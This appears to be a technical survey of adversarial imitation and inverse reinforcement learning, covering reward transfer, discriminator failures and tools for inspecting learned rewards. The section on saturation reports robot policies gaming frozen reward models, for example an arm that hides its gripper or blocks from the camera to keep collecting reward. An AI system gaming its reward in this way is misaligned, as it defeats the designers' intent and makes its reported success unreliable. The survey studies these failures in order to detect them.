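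Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward can explain the expert perfectly in one environment and still have any chosen average values in a second, for the state-action pairs whose outcomes differ between the two. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this negative result by showing that transfer is not safe in general, however small the difference in dynamics, and that changing the discount factor can also make it fail.

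AIRL escapes these results only because g(s) does not depend on the action or the next state. Its guarantee assumes that the expert cares about states alone, which the demonstrations don't establish but can sometimes refute. Cao and colleagues showed that a policy is compatible with a state-only reward only if a set of equations has a solution. The set has one unknown per state and, for each state, one equation for every action beyond the first. With many actions, the equations outnumber the unknowns, so most policies would fail. If there is no solution, they suggest choosing the values that come closest to solving the equations, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions as small as possible. In a small environment, one could run this check before trusting g, but a walking robot has too many states for it.

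Cao and colleagues also found a gap in AIRL's more general theorem, which allows dynamics that involve chance. Its proof concludes that all possible next states have the same potential, but under such dynamics the actions only have to agree on the average potential of the next state. In an environment with a single action, for instance, all states may be linked, yet watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward. They proved that linking is sufficient if each state also has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. The two-state robot meets this condition because, while upright, it has two possible next states and two actions with different odds. The cost of 0.84 per ground visit is therefore the only answer that depends on the state alone, up to a constant.

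### Is the method or the training at fault?

Several researchers reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly in their own experiments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected these reports in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. Many of the poor results came from experiments that used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus, whereas proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from fresh data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend using PPO to recover the reward and SAC to train the new policy on it.

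They tested this on five transfers: three between mazes, one from the normal ant to the disabled ant, and one from the normal ant to an ant with legs twice as long. The recommended combination did well on all five and came close to a policy trained on the true reward, while rewards recovered with SAC transferred badly. They also took six snapshots of the reward from the last part of training, and all six transferred well. This somewhat eases the worry that a reward taken late in training has lost its earlier signals. However, the reward has to settle before it is used, and in the ant task it was still changing after 4 million steps and had settled after 9 million.

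The explanation for SAC's failure is weaker than the experimental evidence for it. The first paper attributes the failure to SAC's entropy bonus, which makes the recovered reward depend partly on the old policy. This dependence appears because Zhang and colleagues assume an expert who maximises reward alone, whereas AIRL's derivation assumes one who also values randomness. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) instead attributes the failure to the extra variance from reweighting old data, but standard SAC does not reweight its data in this way.

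Both papers also replace the condition of linked states. In their counterexample, the agent in the middle state stays there or moves to either of two outer states, each with probability 1/3, and it can never leave an outer state. All three states are linked, but the potentials need not be equal. The new condition is that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. Roughly, the environment must not have two separate parts where the expert can get trapped. The argument applies in the limit as γ approaches 1.

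This condition is not sufficient either. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where the next state is 0 with probability 3/4 whatever the agent does. The rank of P − I is 1, as required. But because the expert's actions have no effect, they provide no information about the reward, and a reward with its sign reversed explains them as well as the true one. (Zhang and colleagues assume a single best action in each state, but add that ties would not affect the result.) The rank condition fails because it averages over the expert's actions, while the information about the reward is in the differences between actions.

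The second paper argues that the rank condition nearly always holds in large environments. It models the dynamics as a random matrix in which every state can lead to every other, apart from a limited number of obstacles. A walking robot can't move directly from any posture to any other, so the argument gives little reason to expect the condition to hold for robots. The advice to recover the reward with PPO has better support than the theory behind it.

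Other methods kept the split between reward and shaping but changed the components. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bases the potential on empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. Its reward depends on the action as well as the state, so by Fu and colleagues' second theorem the reward cannot be correct under all dynamics, though it may be correct under the ones that matter. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reuses old data during training and repeats the original transfer tasks with no demonstrations in the changed environment.

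### Watching the expert in more than one environment

Instead of assuming a state-only reward, researchers can collect more informative data. Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward usually determine it up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough. A single policy mixes the reward for the next step with the value of everything after it. Changing the discount factor changes the weight of the later rewards but not the immediate one, which separates the two. For the two-state robot, watching the expert on safe ground would be enough to distinguish the advantage, the second list and the state-only cost, because they predict long strides 12.5%, 89% and 50% of the time, respectively. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this approach, which works even if the reward depends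 on the action.

These results assume that one knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave an example where finite data may not be enough. They paired the environment where actions have no effect with one where a single action in a single state changes the next-state probabilities by β. For any β above zero, the pair satisfies the exact condition for recovering the reward. But if β is small, the reward with the wrong sign still makes both experts nearly optimal, so a finite set of demonstrations may not rule it out. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy trained on that reward leads to the wrong state.

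They therefore replaced the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are, based on the angles between the sets of shaping terms that each one permits. If the angles are large enough, a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal will transfer to any dynamics with a bounded loss. With one expert and no restriction on the reward, they could guarantee transfer only when the dynamics change slightly. AIRL usually learns from one expert in one environment, so this guarantee does not cover a change as large as disabling a leg.

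Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's mass or friction, but each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. Their method first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. An environment is informative if a small change in the reward would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there.

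After n rounds, the worst loss over the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to recover an equally transferable reward. But it uses no discriminator, and it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that one knows how randomly the expert acts. The strongest guarantees for transfer thus come from returning to the kind of reward Abbeel and Ng used, which GAIL abandoned because nobody knew the right features for a walking robot.

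### A reward that transfers may still be unreadable

If AIRL's conditions all hold, g equals the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it will behave correctly in a new maze or with a new body. But if g is a large network, the reward is still encoded in thousands of weights, and the theorem doesn't provide a readable description of it.

In the maze, Fu and colleagues could plot the learned reward on a map and see that it contained little shaping. The plot is meaningful because g does not depend on the action and, in theory, no longer depends on the policy. The ant's state has too many dimensions to map, but g is linear there, so each weight belongs to one measured quantity, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving table. The ant's reward is readable because the designer chose a linear function, not because of the adversarial training.

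A transfer test can't replace inspecting the learned reward itself. The ant's score of 130.3 shows that g captured some of what makes the true reward work, but we can't tell from the score what g missed or what behavior it would encourage in a third environment.

A readable reward does not necessarily transfer either. The shaped reward in the three-state example has four entries, and it is easy to see what each one rewards. It would be just as clear as a few lines of code, but it would still send the agent to B once the two actions swapped their effects.

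## How does a discriminator go wrong, and what shows it?

Training pushes a discriminator to separate the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour by any difference it can detect. Some of these differences, such as the lighting when the demonstrations were recorded, have nothing to do with the task. A discriminator that relies on such spurious features can classify very accurately while providing a useless reward for training the policy.

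### How the background takes over

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a red block, and the discriminator receives only camera images. The block is in the air in half of the expert's frames but in only 5% of the policy's. A lifted block is therefore 10 times as common in the expert's frames as in the policy's, and a block on the table is about half as common (0.53 times). With the best discriminator, the reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + r), where r is the ratio of expert to policy frequency. The reward is 2.40 for a frame with a lifted block and 0.42 for a frame with the block on the table.

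Suppose the background also differs, and the policy's kind of background is 1,000 times rarer in the demonstrations. Both density ratios fall by a factor of 1,000, and the rewards drop to 0.010 and 0.0005. Lifting still gets the higher reward, but the gap has shrunk from about 2 to less than 0.01, which training noise can easily hide.

The difference formula, log D − log(1 − D), would keep the advantage at 2.94 with either background, but only if the discriminator were optimal. Once a real network classifies every frame correctly from the background, it has almost no error left, so training does little to make it respond to the block.

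This problem gets worse as the policy improves. Once the policy also holds the block up in half of its frames, only the background separates the two data sets. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this is why a policy can start to succeed and then get worse. They suspect that image generators suffer less from the problem because a generator controls every pixel, while a robot can't control the brightness of the room or where the blocks start.

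### Two extra blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms and camera images. For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations by people who steered the arm with a hand controller. A policy scored one point for every step in which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

GAIL learned to lift a red block but failed when a blue and a green block were added, even though the robot could ignore them. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration regardless of what the arm did. As a check, training episodes were started from the block positions in the demonstrations, which made memorising them useless. An improved version of GAIL then did much better. Behavioural cloning, which has no discriminator, did about as well with the extra blocks as without them.

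Hiding all block positions from the discriminator would not help, because it needs the position of the red block to reward lifting. The proposed method, TRAIL, instead uses frames in which nobody has done anything yet. The first 10 frames of an episode contain almost no task behaviour, so a discriminator that can tell the expert's early frames from the policy's must be using something irrelevant. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

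G(all frames) − G(early frames)

where G is the ordinary classification objective. The second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and it makes the discriminator unlearn whatever it was using there.

TRAIL also cuts the policy's training episodes short, restarting each one once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for 10 steps in a row. Successful behaviour therefore remains rare in the policy's data, so a lifted block still indicates the expert. The table shows the approximate best scores in the first 12 hours of training, with and without random distortions of the images (changes in brightness, cropping, rotation and added noise).

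| Task | Method | With distortions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift, two extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift, two extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

Early stopping is enough for the simple task, but the version with extra blocks requires both the early-frame term and the distortions. In another test, the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations. TRAIL still did better than the demonstrator, while GAIL with early stopping got worse, even though the distortions included random colour changes.

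The method depends on the designer finding frames that differ only in irrelevant ways. This is easy when an arm starts at rest above a table, but harder for a walking robot, whose first step is already part of the task. Early frames also can't reveal a cue that appears only later, such as a person's hesitation before grasping.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried to do without hand-picked frames. They reason that a real sign of expertise should separate expert from policy equally well in every setting, for example with different demonstrators, while a spurious one works better in some settings than in others. Their method multiplies the discriminator's output by a dummy factor fixed at 1 and measures how the classification error in each setting would change if the factor changed. If changing the factor would reduce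 the error in some setting, the discriminator is over- or underconfident there, and the method penalizes it. The method needs data from varied settings, and it would not penalize reliance on a gripper colour shared by all the demonstrations, because that colour works equally well in every setting.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit from the penalised discriminator in a two-dimensional navigation task, but it outperformed the ordinary one in only 16 of the 32 combinations they tried. On four locomotion tasks it did better in every comparison, and with soft actor-critic it raised GAIL's score on Ant from 2,163 to 4,291. However, those tasks had no deliberately added spurious feature, so the gain could come from a general smoothing effect. Ovinnikov and Buhmann did not test camera images, and they acknowledge that the method needs more theoretical analysis.

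### Too little reward, or too much

If a discriminator separates the policy's behavior from the demonstrations too easily, D is close to 0 for everything the policy does, and good and bad attempts earn almost the same reward. This is called saturation. Spurious features are one cause, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, describe another that affects humanoid robots. To make a robot copy human motion, engineers first map the recorded motion onto the robot's body, which can make the feet slide or sink into the floor. A simulated robot can't reproduce these errors because it has to obey the simulator's physics, so the discriminator can use them to recognize the demonstrations. PDM therefore trains a second policy to follow the recordings in the simulator and uses that policy's motions as the expert data.

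Żołna and colleagues simulated complete saturation by giving every expert frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame a reward of 0. The policy still reached about half of TRAIL's score on the simple lifting task, probably because their method also trains the policy on the demonstrations, so it can learn that the states in them are valuable. With the extra blocks, it scored less than 5. Partial success therefore doesn't prove that the discriminator can tell good behaviour from bad.

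Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, compare saturation with the opposite failure. They trained a reward model on states with known rewards, froze it and let a policy maximise its output. The policy found states where the model was wrong:

- A simulated walker struck a walking pose and stood still.
- A robot arm dropped the object it was supposed to lift and continued to collect a high reward, because its gripper was out of the camera's view.
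- An arm that was supposed to stack blocks hid all of them from the camera.

Training the discriminator alongside the policy offers some protection against tricks such as hiding the gripper. If the policy starts doing this, those frames enter its data, and the next discriminator updates lower their score. But the updates also lower the score of frames where the policy succeeds, because the discriminator is trained to label everything the policy does as non-expert.

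Xu and Denil's solution is to treat the policy's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture, and let L be the average error from labelling some data as failures. If the demonstrations are representative of success, then

(1 − η) × L(failures) = L(policy's data) − η × L(demonstrations)

The right-hand side needs no labels for the policy's attempts, so one can train a success classifier without knowing which attempts succeeded. On a lifting task with 50 demonstrations, this version of GAIL performed nearly as well as the expert and learned faster than ordinary GAIL. On a harder stacking task, ordinary GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. This version did much better than ordinary GAIL but fell short of the expert.

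The same kind of classifier can limit how much an agent exploits a frozen reward model. Xu and Denil trained it to recognise states similar to the model's training data and set the reward to zero everywhere else, so the robot arm received no reward once its gripper left the image. Without this filter, the rewards were too high. When they trained the filter with the ordinary labels instead, it overfitted and the rewards were too low.

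The weak point is η, the assumed share of successes. The true share rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed at 0.5, a value they found by trial. When they set it too low, the discriminator rated everything a failure, and when they set it too high, it rated everything a success.

### Debugging from the curves

An engineer whose policy fails can look at the discriminator's accuracy and loss, at the mean reward, and at rollouts, which are recordings of the policy in action. The curves all have at least two explanations:

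| Observation | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 50%, loss near 0.69 | The policy matches the expert | The discriminator is too weak to find the differences |
| Accuracy near 100%, loss near 0 | Training has just begun and the policy is still clumsy | The discriminator has memorised the demonstrations or found a spurious feature |
| Mean reward rises | The policy is improving | The discriminator is getting weaker |
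| Mean reward stays flat | Policy and discriminator are improving together | The policy has stopped learning |

The mean reward is hard to interpret because its scale changes during training. Suppose the policy stays the same while a stronger penalty on the discriminator moves its output D from 0.1 to 0.4 on the policy's data. The reward −log(1 − D) then rises from 0.11 to 0.51 per step. A policy earns 0.69 per step if it imitates the expert perfectly or if the discriminator has learned nothing, because D is 0.5 in both cases.

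PDM's experiments show how misleading the discriminator's loss can be. Zhang and colleagues took a trained expert policy for a running humanoid, added different amounts of random noise to its actions and trained a second policy to imitate the result. Without noise, the expert visited such a narrow set of states that the discriminator overfitted to them. At a noise level of 0.05, the discriminator's loss settled near 0.69, the value for guessing, but the imitation was most accurate at 0.03, where the loss was lower. At a noise level of 0.1, the loss was about the same as at 0.03, although the noisy expert failed every time.

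In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained the expert policy partly to follow the recorded motion and partly to resemble its imitator. The discriminator's reward stayed at about 0.69 whatever the mixture. When they removed the recorded motion from the expert's reward, neither policy could run, but the discriminator's reward was still 0.69 because the two policies matched each other.

The gap between the average logits of expert and policy data is no better as a measure of quality. PDM had a smaller gap than adversarial motion priors on all 12 motions, but followed the motion more accurately on only seven.

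Rollouts are the best evidence of whether the policy can do the task, but a single checkpoint or a poorly chosen score can be misleading. Diwan and colleagues saw a humanoid's walk deteriorate after 16 million samples in a run that eventually succeeded. In the tabletop game Klask, Sohm and colleagues let their GAIL policy play against itself and reported a goals ratio of 1.14, compared with 1.05 for cloning. But a policy that plays itself should have a ratio of about 1 regardless of skill. The rate at which players lost their own peg in a goal is more informative, and it was worse for GAIL (20% of episodes, compared with 16% for cloning).

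Even clear evidence of failure does not identify the cause. As Zhang and colleagues point out, adversarial rewards are so hard to interpret that an engineer often can't tell whether the problem is the motion data or the training settings.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Held-out demonstrations can reveal whether a discriminator has memorised its training demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 extra demonstrations of lifting with the two additional blocks. GAIL's discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it misclassified these successful expert demonstrations as the policy's. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets about equally throughout training. Xu and Denil found the same pattern with GAIL, but their discriminator still correctly rejected a set of known failures, so a test on failures alone would not have revealed the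 problem.

New demonstrations from the same set-up can't expose a cue that all demonstrations share. If the expert's gripper is always darker than the policy's, a discriminator that looks only at the gripper will still score perfectly on new demonstrations. The early frames from TRAIL can help here, since a discriminator should classify only about half of them correctly. One can also remove a suspected cue and see whether the policy recovers, as in the experiment with the copied block positions. The saliency maps and counterfactual tests in the next section can help identify which cue to remove. With a small enough discriminator, such as the one in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the coefficients alone can reveal a shortcut such as answer length.

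### What regularisation can fix

Most common remedies make the discriminator weaker or smoother. A gradient penalty penalises steep changes in its output, spectral normalisation limits how strongly each layer can amplify a difference in its input, and dropout switches off random units during training. In their study of half a million agents, Orsini and colleagues found spectral normalisation the best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, worked about as well as the gradient penalty. None of these techniques made much difference on the four easiest locomotion tasks. They made more difference on Humanoid and the simulated hand, and the most with human demonstrations, where Xu and Denil's method did best.

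These techniques do not distinguish relevant cues from irrelevant ones. If the background is easier to recognise than the position of the block, a strong penalty can make the problem worse, because the discriminator will stop using the harder cue first. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation on their lifting task, and GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. Image distortions work better when the designer knows what is irrelevant, since randomly changing the brightness makes brightness useless as a cue.

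Other remedies limit the size of the reward. As *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains, an overconfident discriminator can give a poor action a score close to 1, and −log(1 − D) then produces a huge reward. It describes a method that caps the reward. Orsini and colleagues also tested a cap and found only small gains for this formula.

*TAD* (2026), which trains a robot policy on the trajectories of a teacher model, uses label smoothing. Its discriminator's targets are 0.9 on the teacher's data and 0.1 on the student's, instead of 1 and 0. The best possible D then stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so the difference formula gives rewards between −2.2 and 2.2. This prevents spikes, but the reward still saturates. Smoothing reduces the reward advantage of behaviour with a density ratio of 1/100 over behaviour with a ratio of 1/1,000 from 2.3 to 0.08.

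### Is it better to avoid the discriminator?

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. They compared seven methods on four simulated robots, with the same tuning budget for each. The best of the newer methods was moment matching, which needs no trained discriminator. It rewards a state-action pair for its average similarity to the expert's pairs and subtracts its average similarity to the policy's own. These are some of the average scores over five runs:

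| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| PPO with the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| Moment matching | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |

Two other non-adversarial methods scored about −1,400 on HalfCheetah, so avoiding a discriminator is not enough to ensure good performance. Moment matching also used more memory than GAIL, 14.5 gigabytes against 0.6, because it compares every policy pair with every expert pair.

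The comparison is probably unfair to GAIL. Arulkumaran and Lillrank ran it with the difference formula and without absorbing states. As Kostrikov and colleagues warned, this combination can teach a policy to end its episodes early, and a score of 13 on Hopper is consistent with a robot that falls over at once. The reinforcement learning was also weak on Walker2D, which holds back every method except cloning. Even a policy trained on the true reward did only half as well there as the demonstrations.

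Later results don't settle the matter. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results from adversarial methods on the same four types of robot, but in a different simulator and with far more tuning. Chirra and colleagues describe the results of two newer non-adversarial methods, ValueDICE and IQ-Learn, as mixed, and say that adversarial methods often do as well or better. They add that the non-adversarial methods are harder to adapt to demonstrations without actions.

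Other researchers have abandoned adversarial training because of its instability. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) found that an adversarial method could reach expert level on some tasks but not stay there during long training. It replaced the adversarial part with an estimate of how common each behaviour is in the data. *NIL* (2025) attributes the instability to discriminators that overfit quickly, and rewards a robot for resembling a video from a generative model. Diwan and colleagues proposed their fixed reward for the same reason.

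Arulkumaran and Lillrank's advice is still sound as an order in which to try methods. On Hopper, cloning took 18 seconds to train and GAIL took 44 minutes, so checking whether cloning is good enough takes little time. A fixed reward also makes debugging easier, because a rising curve then means that the policy is getting more reward on the same scale. But the policy could be getting more reward without getting better at the task, like Xu and Denil's robot arm, which had moved its gripper out of the camera's view.

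## What does inspecting a trained neural reward reveal?

Engineers can examine a trained reward network directly, before anyone trains a new policy on it. The main tools are:

| Tool | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | The network's gradients | Which inputs the reward is sensitive to |
| Occlusion map | Image inputs | Which parts of the image the reward depends on |
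| Edited inputs | A suspected rule | Whether the reward follows that rule |
| Counterfactual trajectories | An environment that can return to an earlier state | How the reward changes if the agent acts differently |
| Simplification | The ability to query the reward | Whether a messy reward is a simple one plus shaping |
| Reward distance | A second reward and a broad sample of steps | How much two rewards differ in ways that matter |

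All of them work on any learned reward, and most published tests used rewards that did not come from a discriminator.

### Saliency, occlusion and edited inputs

Gradient saliency is the derivative of the reward with respect to each input number, and it describes only small changes around one particular input. Single pixels rarely matter in camera images, so an occlusion map blurs one patch at a time and records how much the reward changes. Both kinds of map suggest what the network might be using. An engineer can test this by editing an input by hand, such as by removing an object from the picture.

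The result also depends on which discriminator output one differentiates. The reward −log(1 − D) barely changes with the logit where D is close to 0, so it looks almost insensitive to everything there, even if the logit depends strongly on the background. Differentiating the logit avoids this.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied these tools to learned rewards, apparently for the first time. They used regression to train each network to predict the true reward for each step from an expert policy. This task is easier than a discriminator's because the labels are correct and never change.

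### A reward for an empty screen

In one test, an agent in a small grid world had to reach a goal block, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The reward network received one image from before each step and one from after. Computing the true reward requires both images, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. But saliency maps showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second image.

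Michaud and colleagues guessed that the reward network had learned to output 1 if no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. Tests on edited images confirmed this. With no block anywhere, the network output about 1 instead of the correct 0. With two blocks, one of which the agent had just covered, it output about 0 instead of the correct 1. With many blocks, the reward was negative. The wrong rule fits the training data perfectly because each training image has only one goal block, which disappears from view exactly when the agent reaches it.

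The researchers then trained policies in a version with a goal in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Policies trained on it still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal gave more reward than anything else. The wrong rule would matter in a world where touching some object deleted all the goal blocks. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and get no true reward.

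Michaud and colleagues also trained reward networks on two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the occlusion maps highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they highlighted the score display. Seaquest updates its display at the moment it pays the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. Breakout updates its display one step too late for that. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier. These are the scores of policies trained with and without the display:

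| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, with display | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout, without | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest, with display | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, without | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The occlusion maps correctly predicted which network's output would change, but not which policies would perform worse. Without the display, the policies trained on the noisy Seaquest reward performed closer to those trained on the true reward, while the Breakout policies fell slightly further behind.

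Inspection can find a wrong rule without showing whether the rule affects behaviour. Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Doubling every reward changes the output a lot but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can completely change the policy, even though the output may change only slightly. They also warn that an inspection that finds no problems can create a false sense of security.

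Their results apply to discriminators only by inference. If a network trained on perfect labels learns a shortcut, a discriminator probably will too, and the robot arm experiments in the previous section support this. Reassuringly, the grid-world reward agreed with the true reward on every kind of step in its training data, even though it was wrong in principle. That finding is harder to extend to discriminators, because their training doesn't guarantee such agreement.

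### Removing differences that don't matter

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) simplify a reward before anyone inspects it. They add a potential-based shaping term, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics, and train the potential to make the resulting reward as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards.

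On a 10 × 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave disguised a simple reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with several shaping terms, one of them random. Their method recovered something close to the original each time. It failed on a reward that AIRL had learned from an expert on the same grid, which remained unreadable and far from the true one. A reward learned from preferences between trajectories also stayed noisy. Both learned rewards were plain tables with one value per step, so a neural network's complexity can't explain these failures. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the two methods had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward.

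Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, measure the difference between two rewards with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and arriving in a random state. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions of it:

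C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γ × (average of M over all states)

It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The choice of sample can determine the result, as the example with states S, A and B shows. The true reward depends on the state, while the other reward is given for action a, which happens to lead to the good state A during training. In standard form, the true reward is 1 for any step into A and −1 for any step into B, while the other reward is 1 for action a in S and −1 for action b in S.

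| Steps in the sample | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Those possible in the training environment | 1 | 0 |
| All combinations of state, action and next state | 0 | 0.71 |
| Those possible after the actions swap effects | −1 | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the loss from using the wrong reward, even in a new environment, if the sample covers every step that the two optimal policies would take there. But the bound is loose because, with γ = 0.99, it multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 times the size of the reward.

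EPIC ignores differences in scale, constant shifts and shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes these changes as preserving the policy, but a constant shift can change the policy if the agent can end the episode, as in the grid worlds with constant rewards. Two rewards at an EPIC distance of 0 can therefore train opposite behaviour.

### Distances for learned rewards

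Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in the maze Fu and colleagues used for AIRL, where a wall moves after the reward is learned. The distances below are computed on steps from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, and the scores are from policies trained from scratch.

| How the reward was learned | Distance from true reward | Original maze | Moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, for comparison | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
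| Regression on true rewards | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences between trajectories | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance separated the usable rewards from the useless ones. AIRL did badly even in the best of five training runs. The state-only version had transferred almost perfectly in the original experiments, possibly because its reward there was linear, whereas the reward here was a network with two hidden layers.

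Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to make the test give a misleading result. It was correct except near one spot behind the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was at most 0.017 when the test used steps from the expert alone or from random behaviour alone, but 0.397 when it used the mixture, which reached more of the maze.

A very broad sample has the opposite problem. EPIC's averages already include impossible steps, such as a robot jumping across a room, where a learned reward's values are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. With steps from random behaviour, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned by regression (0.182), although policies trained on the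 preference reward scored 33 and those trained on the regression reward scored 82.

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to leave out most impossible steps, and it put the two rewards in the right order (0.064 and 0.050). But it assumes the dynamics will stay the same. With a model of the training environment, it would treat the two rewards in the three-state example as equivalent. It is also sensitive to noise where neighbouring steps earn almost the same reward, which is common in robotics. They tested no adversarially trained rewards.

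Both distances need a reference reward, which people who learn from demonstrations usually lack. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and putting more trust in those that agree. Agreement among discriminators is weak evidence, though, because discriminators trained on the same demonstrations may all rely on the same spurious feature.

### Showing what would have earned more

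Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) inspected an adversarially trained reward in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. They trained it with AIRL on 1,000 expert trajectories in a grid world representing a burning building. The true reward was 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using the fire extinguisher.

Each explanation shows two trajectories that start in the same state, and the average reward of each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader can guess that the reward discourages swerving. A search algorithm looks for pairs that are short and similar but earn different rewards. It also favours plausible behaviour, starting states where the choice of action matters, and pairs unlike those already shown.

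The evaluation used a neural network in place of human readers. The network learned from 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features such as the number of people saved. Its predictions for new trajectories had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for at most about a third of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest that there were too few examples, or that the features left out important information. The reward was also noisy and often gave different values to apparently similar situations.

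The method is meant to show how a reward scores multi-step plans, but in a separate test the best search algorithm produced trajectories averaging fewer than three steps. The study covers one reward in one small environment, and nobody has shown that the explanations help people.

### Which snapshot, and against which policy?

Inspecting a co-trained discriminator means choosing a moment in training. Suppose a robot's forward lean is the only thing that distinguishes it from the expert. Both leans follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, around 0 for the expert and around m for the policy. The best logit then changes by −m/4 for each extra degree of lean:

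| Policy's average lean | Change in logit per degree of forward lean |
|---|---|
| 4 degrees forward | −1 |
| 1 degree forward | −0.25 |
| 0 degrees | 0 |
| 1 degree backward | +0.25 |

Saliency maps would accurately show a strong penalty for leaning forward in the first snapshot and a small reward for it in the last.

The inspector also has to choose whose behaviour to test the reward on. In the maze experiment, the policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues infer that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the co-trained policies took but not for those an untrained policy would take. An inspector who looked only at the final policy's trajectories would probably have approved both rewards. Snapshots from earlier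 in training also varied more for AIRL than for regression or preferences, so a single snapshot represents the run poorly.

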